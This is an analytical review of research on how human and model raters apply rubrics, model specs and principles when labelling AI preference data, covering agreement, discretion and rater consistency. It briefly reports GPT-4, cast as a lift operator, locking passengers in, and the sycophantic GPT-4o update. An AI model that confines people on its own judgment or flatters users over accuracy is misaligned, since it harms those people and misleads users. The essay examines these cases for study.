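*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) examines how changes to a rubric affect agreement between human and model raters, both in essay scoring and in tests of whether models follow instructions. Adding representative examples and context to the rubric increased agreement, while more complex criteria and more conservative ways of combining scores tended to reduce it.

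### When the standard stays the same

Labels can change even if the written standard doesn't. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, gave 917 people in the US the same definitions and examples of hate speech and offensive language, and varied only the layout of the task. They collected three labels for each of 3,000 tweets under each of five layouts.

Raters marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech when both categories appeared on one screen, and 33.5% when they went through all their tweets for hate speech first and then again for offensive language. The share marked as offensive ranged from 51.6% to 59.0% across layouts. These differences are about as large as the smaller gaps that Balagopalan and colleagues found between features and rules, so a test of guidelines needs to keep the layout fixed.

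The majority labels for individual tweets also differed a good deal between layouts, with an alpha of only 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. Some of this difference is probably because different people labelled the tweets, but Kern and colleagues didn't run any layout twice, so we can't tell how much. The layout had a modest effect on trained classifiers. Their balanced accuracy on offensive language, which gives equal weight to offensive and inoffensive tweets, ranged from 0.77 to 0.80. Classifiers did no better when their training and test labels came from the same layout.

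Model raters have the same problem, and repeating a prompt won't reveal it. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) gave those 3,000 tweets to seven language models under twelve task designs. They kept the definitions and basic instructions constant, but varied whether the models saw tweets one at a time or in batches, judged the two categories together or separately, and reported their confidence. A model's median kappa with itself was 0.91 when it repeated the same design, but 0.76 when the design changed. Agreement with the human majority was only 0.54.

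The models were also more sensitive to design than people were, although the two groups weren't given identical designs. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech had a standard deviation of 5.1 percentage points across the comparable model designs and 2.7 points across the human layouts. Asking about hate speech and offensive language together made people label fewer tweets as offensive but made the models label more. A developer who tests instructions on people can't assume models will respond the same way.

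*To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) gives another reason to write detailed guidelines for models: they can't ask for clarification partway through the task. OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors could use a chat room to ask the researchers about unclear cases. A model has to choose a reading of the text, and the developer may never learn which one it chose.

Some evidence links the text of a rubric to raters' verdicts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that a classifier that saw only a rubric criterion, not the response, predicted model raters' verdicts better than chance. This could partly be because some criteria are harder to meet than others. The paper doesn't claim that the wording caused the verdicts. Showing that would require rewording a criterion without changing its meaning.

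### Preference comparisons

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of written guidelines on preference labels for assistants. Researchers would have to show similar groups of raters the same pairs of responses, ask one group for their own preferences, and give another a full set of guidelines to apply. OpenAI's collective alignment survey came fairly close, but people gave the preferences and a model applied the Model Spec, so both the rater and the standard differed.

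The closest experiments on comparisons use a simple video game. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of short paths that a vehicle could take across a grid. The vehicle lost one point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. All raters learned the scoring first.

Raters who know the scoring can still compare two paths in different ways. They can count the points each path earns, or they can judge how good the decisions were. Judging the decisions would favour a path that heads for the goal over one that picks up a nearby coin and drives away from the goal. The researchers tried to steer raters towards one method or the other.

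In one experiment, researchers changed only the question, with nine raters for each version. Raters asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" were slightly more likely to choose by counting points than those asked "Which path do you prefer?", a statistically significant difference. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" produced a smaller shift in the intended direction, which could have been chance. In a version of the game with an element of luck, a question designed to encourage one method of choosing significantly shifted raters towards a different one.

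Training had a stronger effect. The researchers taught groups of ten raters to calculate one of the two measures, showed them how to use it, and had them practise with feedback. Both groups then followed their assigned method significantly more closely than untrained raters. When the researchers trained new raters the same way and then moved them to an unfamiliar game, only those taught to count points still showed a significant shift. The researchers suspect that the other method was tiring to calculate, and note that untrained raters were already fairly close to it.

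As in the Twitter result, detailed instruction changed a lot, while a new question changed little. The comparison is loose, because the groups were small and everyone had learned the same scoring. Unlike the tobacco business plan, this task involved no moral or political views for the instructions to override.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained reward models on the choices. In the original game, changing the question shifted raters' choices only slightly, but the resulting reward models produced near-optimal play more often. Training raters to judge decisions helped too. But in the original game, reward models trained on the point-counters' choices performed comparatively poorly, although those raters had followed their instructions closely. The researchers attribute this to how hard it is to recover the game's scoring from that kind of comparison.

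## What is left to raters once a standard is written down?

Even with full guidelines, two raters in Röttger and colleagues' Twitter experiment disagreed about one post in sixteen. Carelessness probably explains some of this, but raters also have to use discretion where a standard has a gap, uses a vague word or contains two principles that conflict.

OpenAI's Model Spec is long and full of examples, yet applying it still takes discretion. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested it on requests that set one value against another. In one, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and an OpenAI model supplied it. The Spec requires factual accuracy but doesn't specify whether leaving out a well-established theory is inaccurate. Two models that checked the response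 against the Spec disagreed about whether it complied.

Other requests bring parts of the Spec into conflict. If a user asks for information that has legitimate research uses but could also be dangerous, refusing violates the instruction to assume best intentions, and answering may violate the safety rules.

The Spec can also give a rater no basis for choosing between responses. When a user asked how to make self-defence tools, OpenAI's models all refused to explain how to build guns from household items. Only some suggested other ways to stay safe, but every response passed the compliance check. A rater who had to pick the better of two would need their own standard.

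### Consensus, conflict and indifference

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* offers a way to count such cases. For each principle on a list, someone judges which of two responses follows it better, or whether neither does. The pair then falls into one of three groups:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours a response, and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** some principles favour one response and some the other.
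- **Indifference:** no principle favours either response.

When the written principles agree on which response is better (consensus), the rater has no discretion. When they conflict, the rater decides which principle takes priority, and when none of them favors either response (indifference), the rater can choose for any reason.

Write Pref = 1 for a preference for the first response, −1 for the second and 0 for neither. If a rater *a* and a principle *c* favour the same response, Pref_a × Pref_c is 1, and if they favour opposite responses it is −1. The paper's first measure is arbitrariness, which is how often a rater goes against a consensus:

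Arbitrariness(a) = P(Pref_a × Pref_c = −1 for some principle c | consensus, Pref_a ≠ 0)

The second is supremacy, which is how often a rater sides with principle *c* when it conflicts with principle *d*:

Supremacy of c over d = P(Pref_a × Pref_c = 1 | Pref_c × Pref_d = −1, Pref_a ≠ 0)

Both exclude pairs where the rater has no preference. The ten medical-advice comparisons below are invented, but their principles come from an example in the paper.

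| Pair | Be accurate | Refer to experts | Reduce anxiety | Outcome | Rater's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | First | – | Consensus | First |
| 2 | – | Second | – | Consensus | Second |
| 3 | First | – | First | Consensus | First |
| 4 | Second | – | – | Consensus | First |
| 5 | First | – | Second | Conflict | First |
| 6 | Second | – | First | Conflict | Second |
| 7 | First | First | Second | Conflict | Second |
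| 8 | – | Second | First | Conflict | Second |
| 9 | – | – | – | Indifference | First |
| 10 | – | – | – | Indifference | Second |

The rater went against one consensus out of four, on pair 4, so arbitrariness is 25%. Perhaps the first response got a dose slightly wrong and the rater either missed it or noticed but cared more that the response was easier to follow, a quality that isn't on the list. The measure counts the choice as arbitrary in either case.

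Accuracy and reducing anxiety conflict on pairs 5, 6 and 7. The rater favored accuracy in two of them, so its supremacy over reducing anxiety is 2/3. The exception is pair 7, where the user might have asked about a changing mole. The rater chose the response explaining that most moles are harmless over the one that mentions melanoma and recommends a dermatologist. Referral and reducing anxiety conflict on pairs 7 and 8, and the rater favored each once, so the supremacy of either over the other is 1/2. Accuracy and referral never conflict, so their supremacy is undefined.

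The researchers combine these results into a priority weight for each principle, using the same S-shaped curve as the Bradley–Terry model. Accuracy's supremacy of 2/3 over reducing anxiety makes its weight higher by ln 2, or about 0.69. Reducing anxiety ties with referral, so the weights predict that accuracy would also beat referral two times in three, although this rater never had to choose between the two.

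### What the study found

The researchers applied 21 principles to the harmlessness part of Anthropic's preference data and to PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University. GPT-4o judged which response in each pair better followed each principle. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. The remaining pairs showed consensus or indifference, and each principle on its own favored neither response in more than half of the pairs.

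| Rater | Arbitrariness, Anthropic data | Arbitrariness, PKU data |
|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| Three reward models per dataset | 21–23% | 13–18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% |

The paper's conclusion that human raters often use their discretion arbitrarily is too strong, because nobody had given the raters the principles it judged them by. Neither dataset came with a full list, so the researchers borrowed one from Collective Constitutional AI, a public consultation on rules for an assistant. Anthropic had let its raters use their own ideas of harm. The 28.9% therefore measures how far those ideas differed from the borrowed list as GPT-4o applied it, and is not an error rate. The PKU dataset did have set harm categories, which may be one reason its figure is lower.

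GPT-4o's readings of the principles are also open to question. In one pair, a user remarks that some people will always be rich and some poor. One response distinguishes unequal wealth from unequal opportunity, and the other asks whether the user thinks social hierarchy is natural. GPT-4o preferred the first response under five principles, including human equality and the common good. It preferred the second only under "avoid professional advice", though neither response gives professional advice. Without that odd reading, the pair would have counted as a consensus instead of a conflict.

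GPT-4o's near-zero score is probably an artefact, as the researchers acknowledge, because they compared the model with its own judgments of the principles. The other two commercial models may also have had an advantage over people. Models could answer that neither response was clearly better, and the measure ignores those pairs. Human preference data rarely includes that option, so people had to decide close cases that a model could skip.

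The supremacy results are more informative. No principle won every conflict, but on Anthropic's data, people sided most with the principles against conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty. They sided least with helpfulness, obedience and free speech, which makes sense in data about harm.

The commercial models ranked the principles differently from people. The paper measures this difference as the share of pairs of principles that two raters rank in opposite order. Reward models trained on the human labels differed from people on 14% and 21% of pairs, compared with 35% for GPT-4o, 37% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 53% for DeepSeek-V3. Replacing people with one of the commercial models would have changed which principles took priority, although GPT-4o's readings also affect this result.

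### Judges and raters

Judges face the same problem when a statute doesn't settle a case. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models with judges and draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Hart argued that rules for the future are hard to write because lawmakers can't foresee all the facts and haven't decided what they want in situations they never imagined. When rules and earlier decisions don't determine the outcome, a court has to balance the competing interests. Ronald Dworkin, a critic of Hart, distinguished rules, which either apply or don't, from principles, which have weight and can be outweighed by other principles and still be valid. "Be helpful" and "avoid harm" are principles in Dworkin's sense.

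A judge gives reasons, a higher court can overturn the decision, and case law develops slowly enough for people to correct it. Rating lacks these safeguards, and a rater usually records only a choice. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* therefore likens current practice to a "kangaroo court". But unlike a ruling, which can bind other courts, a single preference label barely moves a reward model. Something closer to case law emerges only when many raters resolve the same conflict in the same way, and the labels alone don't show whether they did.

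Razeghi (2026) makes a more general argument in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, drawing on hermeneutics, the philosophy of interpretation. Before anyone can apply a principle to a case, they have to decide which facts matter, how broadly to read the principle and how much weight to give it against others. Adding principles doesn't remove this step, because the new ones need interpretation too. A dataset can therefore appear to follow a set of principles when raters, tie-breaking rules or the aggregation method determined the decisive judgments. Razeghi wants developers to record why one principle overrode another, so that others can review the decision.

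This seems right, but it doesn't show how much discretion matters in practice. Every reader has to interpret the Model Spec to judge the tobacco business plan, but nearly all should reach the same verdict because the answer is in the Spec. Interpretation is a problem only when careful readers reach different verdicts, and how often that happens is an empirical question.

### Handing the standard to a model

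Zhang and colleagues had three models check 5,000 responses against the full Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as violations or unclear, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Any two models agreed on 68–77% of responses, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. The researchers examined the disagreements and attributed most to different readings of the Spec, not to oversights.

A developer who replaced o3 with Claude 4 Sonnet would have flagged about a third more of these responses under the same standard. But Claude was not always stricter. When a user asked for a bank's loan-approval algorithm, one response gave a simplified teaching example instead. Claude passed it, while o3 failed it for omitting a disclaimer about financial advice.

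Zhang and colleagues' requests were hard by design, so the models would probably agree more often on ordinary ones. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), five open-weight models judged 1,000 real conversations against 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude. For 20 of the rules, more than half of the conversations did not get a unanimous verdict.

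The lack of unanimity is less serious than it sounds, because five models that each independently differ from the usual verdict 13% of the time will fail to be unanimous about half the time. He et al. also reworded the rules. The original constitution asked which of two responses "most supports and encourages freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood", and the new version required every response to support and encourage them. A rater comparing two answers about spreadsheets could call that principle irrelevant, but it's hard to say whether a single answer about spreadsheets complies.

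In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) had models write principles that might explain people's choices between assistant responses in three preference datasets. They then applied the principles to new pairs in different ways. In one, a model read the whole list and chose a response. In another, a model voted separately on each principle and software counted the votes. With the same principles, the two methods chose the same response only 73% of the time. Filtering and rewriting the principles raised this to 78%.

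Changing the model also mattered. When two models agreed that a principle applied, they agreed on which response it favoured 72% of the time. A single model repeating the task agreed with itself only about 80% of the time, so about 20 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement between models could come from ordinary inconsistency and about 8 from different readings of the principle.

Replacing human raters with a model therefore moves much of the discretion to whoever picks the model and the method for combining principles. It is harder to see there, because one model labelling each pair once produces no disagreements to investigate.

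The original Constitutional AI method also concealed conflicts between principles, because the model judged each comparison by one principle drawn at random and never had to weigh two against each other. Over many comparisons, the outcome of a conflict depended partly on how many principles favoured each side. Adding a second principle about harm would shift the balance towards caution, even if the developer only meant it to clarify the first.

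### More detailed rules

Writing a standard more carefully can reduce disagreement over how to apply it. He et al. had a model rewrite five of the most ambiguous rules, then tested the new versions on a single model that read each rule in twelve ways, based on methods courts use to interpret statutes. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when every reading gives the same verdict and 1 when the verdicts split evenly. One rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The rewritten rule required them not to "promote or condone" these things, and average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027.

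Rewriting the rule made the verdicts consistent partly by dropping a duty to speak out against cruelty. A soup recipe, for example, plainly satisfies the new rule but arguably violates the old one. Most of the seven people who reviewed the chosen revisions still saw no substantial change in meaning.

Making a standard more detailed has another drawback. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* points out that a narrower principle conflicts with others less often but also applies to fewer cases, so more pairs fall under indifference. Adding principles to cover those pairs creates new conflicts.

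He and colleagues also tried leaving the rules unchanged and telling the models how to read them, for example literally or according to their purpose. On all five rules they tested, disagreement was the highest, or close to the highest, when the models got no such guidance. However, not every method helped with every rule, and literal and purposive readings sometimes gave opposite verdicts, so whoever chooses the method decides part of what the rule means.

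### Precedents

Courts also rely on earlier decisions, and Caputo argues that developers should combine rules and cases in a similar way. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) compared precedents with written guidelines, though on content moderation for three Reddit communities and toxicity ratings for two demographic groups, not on preference labels. Raters saw similar past cases and marked which ones were true precedents. The decisions in those cases determined the verdict.

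In four of the five groups, precedents outperformed guidelines by 16–23 percentage points for people and 21–33 points for language models. The gains were significant only when the precedents were binding, not when raters read the cases and then decided for themselves. Much of the benefit therefore came from taking the final decision away from raters, although they still chose which precedents applied. The test also favoured precedents, because answers counted as correct if they matched the group's actual decisions, and the precedents were earlier decisions of the same kind.

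Bad precedents can badly distort later decisions. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), models decided borderline refund and insurance requests after seeing three past cases. When the cases were near-copies of the request, changing their recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by about 30–55 points in three models.

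In one example, a customer wanted a refund for a game after an update removed its online mode. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in none of six attempts when the past cases were marked as denied, and in all six when the same cases were marked as approved. One of those cases involved an account banned from the game, and under the written policy a banned account loses its right to a refund. Past cases from a different request had an effect of 9 points, compared with 43 for near-copies. Searching for the most similar cases therefore also finds those that would do the most harm if someone had decided them wrongly.

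Raters can also disagree about how far a precedent extends. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenAI's models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. They think this contradicts the Spec's example of a business plan for a cigarette company. But such a plan needn't contain anything false, whereas the essay's central claim is false, so a rater could reasonably decide that the example doesn't apply.

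Chen and Zhang asked raters only whether a precedent applied, not why, because writing a full argument for every case would have been too much work. This leaves out the reasons that Razeghi wants developers to keep.

### Ranked principles and escalation

A strict ranking of principles settles conflicts between them with little effort. If accuracy comes first, referral second and reducing anxiety last, the ranking settles pairs 5 to 8 in the medical example, and the rater's choice on pair 7 becomes an error. The ranking doesn't help with pairs 9 and 10, where no principle applies.

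A strict ranking would let a trivial gain in accuracy outweigh any amount of needless fear. OpenAI avoided this in its InstructGPT instructions by softening the ranking with the words "much" and "slightly", which raters then had to interpret.

Ranked rules need interpretation too. In an experiment by He and colleagues, GPT-4 was told that it was operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which put preventing harm to humans above obeying them. A passenger had mentioned a lockdown because of a deadly virus, and a couple who seemed unaware of it insisted on going to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in. When asked again after some time had supposedly passed, it let them out because holding them any longer might do more harm than good. The ranking didn't settle whether imprisonment itself counted as harm.

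Clifford and colleagues ranked principles by how accurately each predicted past choices, then tested the ranking on preference data by letting the highest-ranked applicable principle decide each pair. With the refined principles, this method matched people's choices 62.5% of the time, compared with 64.6% for counting votes and 65.5% for a model that read the whole list. A developer might accept that small loss for a rule that anyone can check, but a ranking based on the developer's values might match people's choices less often.

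Developers can also send hard cases to someone with the authority to revise the standard. Clifford and colleagues suggest flagging pairs whose label changes when a different model or method applies the principles. Zhang and colleagues looked for requests on which OpenAI's models gave very different responses. In the group with the most disagreement, all five models' responses failed the compliance check on 9.7% of requests, compared with 0.7% in the group with the least. The researchers treat failure by all five models as a sign that the Spec may be at fault. Disagreement helps find these requests, but reviewers would still read about ten flagged requests for each one they found.

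If principles conflict in 15–20% of pairs, a developer collecting 100,000 labels would have to review 15,000–20,000 of them to cover every conflict. Escalating only the pairs that raters disagree about would take less work, but it would miss misreadings that raters share.

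## Does asking for a rater's own preference record a stable preference?

A developer can avoid many of these interpretation problems by asking raters which response they prefer, because raters then have no written standard to misread. But people often give different answers when asked the same question twice.

Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, tested this with hate speech labels. They gave bilingual raters a one-sentence definition and two examples, and otherwise left them to their own judgment. At least two weeks later, the same raters labelled the same 96 texts again, half of them in a different language from the first time. The 22 raters who passed every attention check repeated their earlier label 74.5% of the time. Changing the language didn't make them less consistent.

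Two rounds of labelling can't distinguish between two explanations for that figure. Raters might have firm views on half the texts and answer at random on the rest, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. Or they might lean one way on every text and give their usual answer 85% of the time, which gives 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5%. The developer can learn something about what raters think from every label in the second case, but from only half of them in the first.

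### No opinion, a new opinion or a different question

Survey researchers have studied both possibilities for decades, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) applies their work to preference data. An answer from someone with no opinion is called a non-attitude. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to their answers months earlier, as if many had answered at random. Jon Krosnick later argued that people without opinions answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Answers change a lot when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

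A constructed preference is one a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that people may choose A over B and still put a higher number on B. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found in 1981 that people choose differently depending on whether a question describes the same outcomes as lives saved or as deaths.

People can also have stable opinions but read a word such as "helpful" differently, which psychologists call measurement non-invariance.

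Suppose a developer shows four raters the tobacco responses in January and again in February, and asks which is more helpful:

| Rater | January | February | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Business plan | Ethical questions | Has no opinion and picks one to finish the task |
| B | Business plan | Ethical questions | Had just read several evasive responses in January, and an article about lung cancer in February |
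| C | Business plan | Business plan | Thinks "helpful" means doing what the user asked |
| D | Ethical questions | Ethical questions | Thinks "helpful" means looking after the user's long-term interests |

A consistency check compares each rater's answers with that rater's earlier answers, so it catches A and B but not C and D. C and D seem to disagree about tobacco, but they may only understand a word differently. The developer could find out by interviewing them about their choices. With more data, the developer could also look for groups of raters who answer most questions alike but split on one.

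The check doesn't distinguish A from B either. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest rewording the question as well, since a constructed preference should be sensitive to wording. But someone answering at random would also change their answer when the question is reworded.

### The PRISM and PluriHarms reanalysis

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent raters in two descriptive datasets. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people chatted with 21 models about topics of their choice and scored the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1–100. For *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people in the US scored 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful a helpful answer would be.

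The researchers looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (36%) were.

Both counts include differences that raters had good reason to make. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical responses. In the other 71, the responses differed, so the rater was doing the task by scoring them differently.

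The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged that four of these pairs differed in harm. In one of the four, for example, one prompt asked how a school records grades and the other asked what personal details it records. In 27% of the 392 ratings of such pairs, raters gave the more harmful prompt a clearly higher score, which Ghafouri and colleagues class as consistent in their appendix. These ratings account for about 106 of the 240 supposed inconsistencies.

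The total number of PRISM pairs also differs between parts of the paper. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, the paper reports 43,933 pairs instead of 683, with 55% of them inconsistent. It doesn't explain the difference. PRISM raters saw up to four responses to the opening message in each of 8,011 conversations. That makes up to six pairs per conversation, or 48,066 in total, so the larger count may consist mostly of different responses to the same message.

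A stricter test kept only cases where the prompt, response and model were all identical. This left 44 cases, with an average difference of 35 points, which the researchers sorted into four categories:

| Category | Cases | Example | Scores from one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model | 87, 54 |
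| Measurement artefact, such as inattention | 4 | A response that repeated the user's message word for word | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

The "Hello" scores are hard to explain as a preference. They are also extreme, because they come from 44 cases that the researchers selected for inconsistency. The 57% that were non-attitudes are a share of those cases, not of all ratings. The paper doesn't report how often raters scored identical items consistently.

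The categories depend on the researchers' judgment too. They reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so they classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings, thanks and similar messages as non-attitudes. They present the link between content and category as support for their scheme, but they had used content to help assign the categories.

Other researchers have found such judgments difficult. In *Consistency is Key* (2023, revised 2025), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues had two experts label items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The experts' agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task, and their final labels did not predict which items raters would answer inconsistently.

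In some of the 44 repeats, the rater may have seen both copies of the response at the same time. After the opening message, PRISM showed raters two responses from the same model, and for a short message these could easily be identical. One of the examples is a reply to a user thanking the assistant for its advice, which must come from later in a conversation. A rater who saw the same reply twice on one screen might have moved only one slider. Four of the nine examples in the paper include a score of exactly 50, which would make sense if the slider started in the middle.

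PluriHarms gives cleaner evidence that wording matters. On the three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request to maximise a reactor's power by changing boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. Raters as a group scored the first request 15 points higher. Some raters may have had a stable view of harm but not known enough about reactors to realise that the second request was dangerous.

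### Scores and choices

Changes in scores don't always change preference labels. Suppose a rater gives the tobacco business plan 80 and the ethical questions 60 on Monday, then 55 and 35 on Friday. Both scores fell by 25 points, so both count as inconsistent, but the rater still prefers the plan. If the scores had been 61 and 60, a two-point shift in either could have reversed the preference. PRISM acknowledges that a slider adds some noise to each person's ratings because it is more demanding than a ranking.

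Whether a rater counts as inconsistent also depends on the threshold. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to rate how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then showed them some pairs again in reverse order. No one's rating changed by more than one point, which the paper counts as high stability. But one point is a quarter of that scale's range, equivalent to 25 points on a 100-point scale, which would exceed the 15-point threshold.

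### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent PluriHarms raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They couldn't measure consistency by repeating items here, because no one had scored the same prompt twice. Instead they sorted prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared how much a person's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied in general:

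inconsistency ratio = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / average variance of random sets of that rater's scores

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores were no more alike within the theme than in a random set of prompts. Most raters averaged below 1, which suggests their judgments had some structure.

But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in harm. Li and colleagues had a model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and selected up to two versions of each for the dataset. For example, five prompts about locks might range from how a lock works to how to break into a house quietly. If one rater scores them 0, 10, 40, 70 and 100, and another gives all five 90, the variances are 1,384 and 0. If random sets of each rater's scores have a variance of 1,000, the ratios are 1.38 and 0. The first rater would therefore be removed for distinguishing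 between harmless and harmful prompts, while the second would count as perfectly consistent.

This may partly explain why raters with low ratios gave higher harm scores. Ghafouri and colleagues take this correlation (−0.65) as evidence that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness. The more consistent half scored prompts 13.2 points higher than the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points, although the paper's abstract describes the full 13.2-point difference as the effect of filtering.

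The 18.6% figure is also uncertain. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters and classified a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The total is 28, or 18.7%, so the published figure may combine the two tests. The dataset deliberately includes many borderline prompts, whose verdicts could easily change with a different five raters, and the researchers don't report how many verdicts changed after removing raters at random.

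Nor did the researchers train a reward model on the filtered data. They say it remains an open question whether filtering would improve one.

### Inattention and random noise

A simpler explanation is that raters weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, and that it varies with content and wording. The hate-speech experiment supports the first point, because self-agreement was similar whether or not the researchers excluded raters who had failed a check. But a rater can pass a few obvious checks and still skim the difficult items. One person in that experiment repeated only 20% of their earlier labels, far fewer than random guessing would produce, so they may have mixed up the two answer options.

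Others might accept that answers are noisy but expect the noise to cancel out. The Bradley–Terry model allows for some inconsistency. If a rater chooses the business plan three times out of four, the inferred score gap is ln 3, or about 1.1. Suppose raters with opinions choose the plan 88% of the time, and a fifth of all labels are coin tosses. The plan then wins about 80% of comparisons, and the inferred gap falls from 2 to 1.4. The reward model still scores the plan higher, but by a smaller margin. In the hate-speech experiment, the majority label also stayed the same between rounds for 88% of texts, although individual raters' labels were much less stable.

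Ghafouri and colleagues agree that developers could use richer noise models, with separate settings for each rater and item, but reply that the kind of inconsistency still matters. They argue that a non-attitude contains no information about values, while a constructed preference contains information that depends on the wording. They add that noise models correct poorly for errors that lean in one direction. The first argument seems right, though a model that estimates reliability separately for greetings and political questions could capture part of the difference. The second is good in principle, but their evidence of a permissive bias depends on the doubtful inconsistency ratio.

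### Features that sway open preferences

Errors could also be systematic if raters without a firm view rely on something easy to see, such as length. Suppose 80% of labels come from raters with a firm view, who choose the shorter of two responses 55% of the time. If the remaining labels are random, the shorter response wins 54% of comparisons. If they all favour the longer response, the shorter one wins only 44%, and the reward model learns to favour length.

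People's scores in PRISM show some of these tendencies. PRISM told the models to keep responses to 50 words or fewer, partly so that length wouldn't influence raters. Even so, longer responses scored higher, as did those with numbered lists or a question at the end. Responses with more line breaks scored lower, as did those with statements such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", and refusals lowered scores further.

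These features explained only 6% of the variation in scores. Some of them aren't superficial, since a person who asked a question has good reason to mark down a refusal. The analysis didn't test accuracy, so it can't show whether raters would choose a long false answer over a short true one.

Before the conversations, PRISM participants rated how important various qualities were to them. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86–89 out of 100. These ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons participants later gave for choosing a response. Nearly everyone had rated these three qualities highly, which left little variation to correlate with anything, so the weak correlations don't necessarily mean that raters forget their principles when they see actual responses.

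OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update is the clearest recent example of training that favored agreement over accuracy, although users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were only one of several suspected causes. Users who give these ratings are also reacting to one response mid-conversation, and may be less careful than a paid rater comparing two.

### Whether guidelines help

Written instructions don't guarantee stable labels. In *Consistency is Key*, 16 people used the original datasets' instructions to label 50 items in each of four tasks, and did so again two weeks later.

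| Task | Agreement with other raters | Agreement with own earlier labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Is its sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Does one sentence follow from, contradict or leave open another? | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Does this expression refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% |

Raters' judgments of whether one sentence followed from another were no more stable than their judgments of whether a text was offensive, although the first question looks more like a matter of fact. The researchers had chosen items that earlier raters disagreed about, so ordinary items would probably produce more stable answers. Developers seldom check whether raters' answers are stable. The same paper found that only 56 of more than 80,000 publications in a major language-research archive reported how often raters agreed with themselves.

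Trained people can be very consistent when a scheme settles most cases. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a specialist labelled the grammar of medieval Latin documents and gave recurring phrases the same labels more than 99% of the time, even weeks or months apart. But the phrases were formulaic, and according to the paper, another person might have applied the scheme differently.

When a scheme leaves more to interpretation, even an expert can change their mind. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels. Months later, the expert divided the texts again in much the same places but often chose different labels.

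Experiments on abusive language suggest the same, but don't isolate the effect of guidelines. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran compare their raters' self-agreement, a kappa of 0.49, with 0.89 in an earlier study of abuse directed at chatbots. The raters in the earlier study were experts under closer supervision, so training or better knowledge of the subject could explain the difference.

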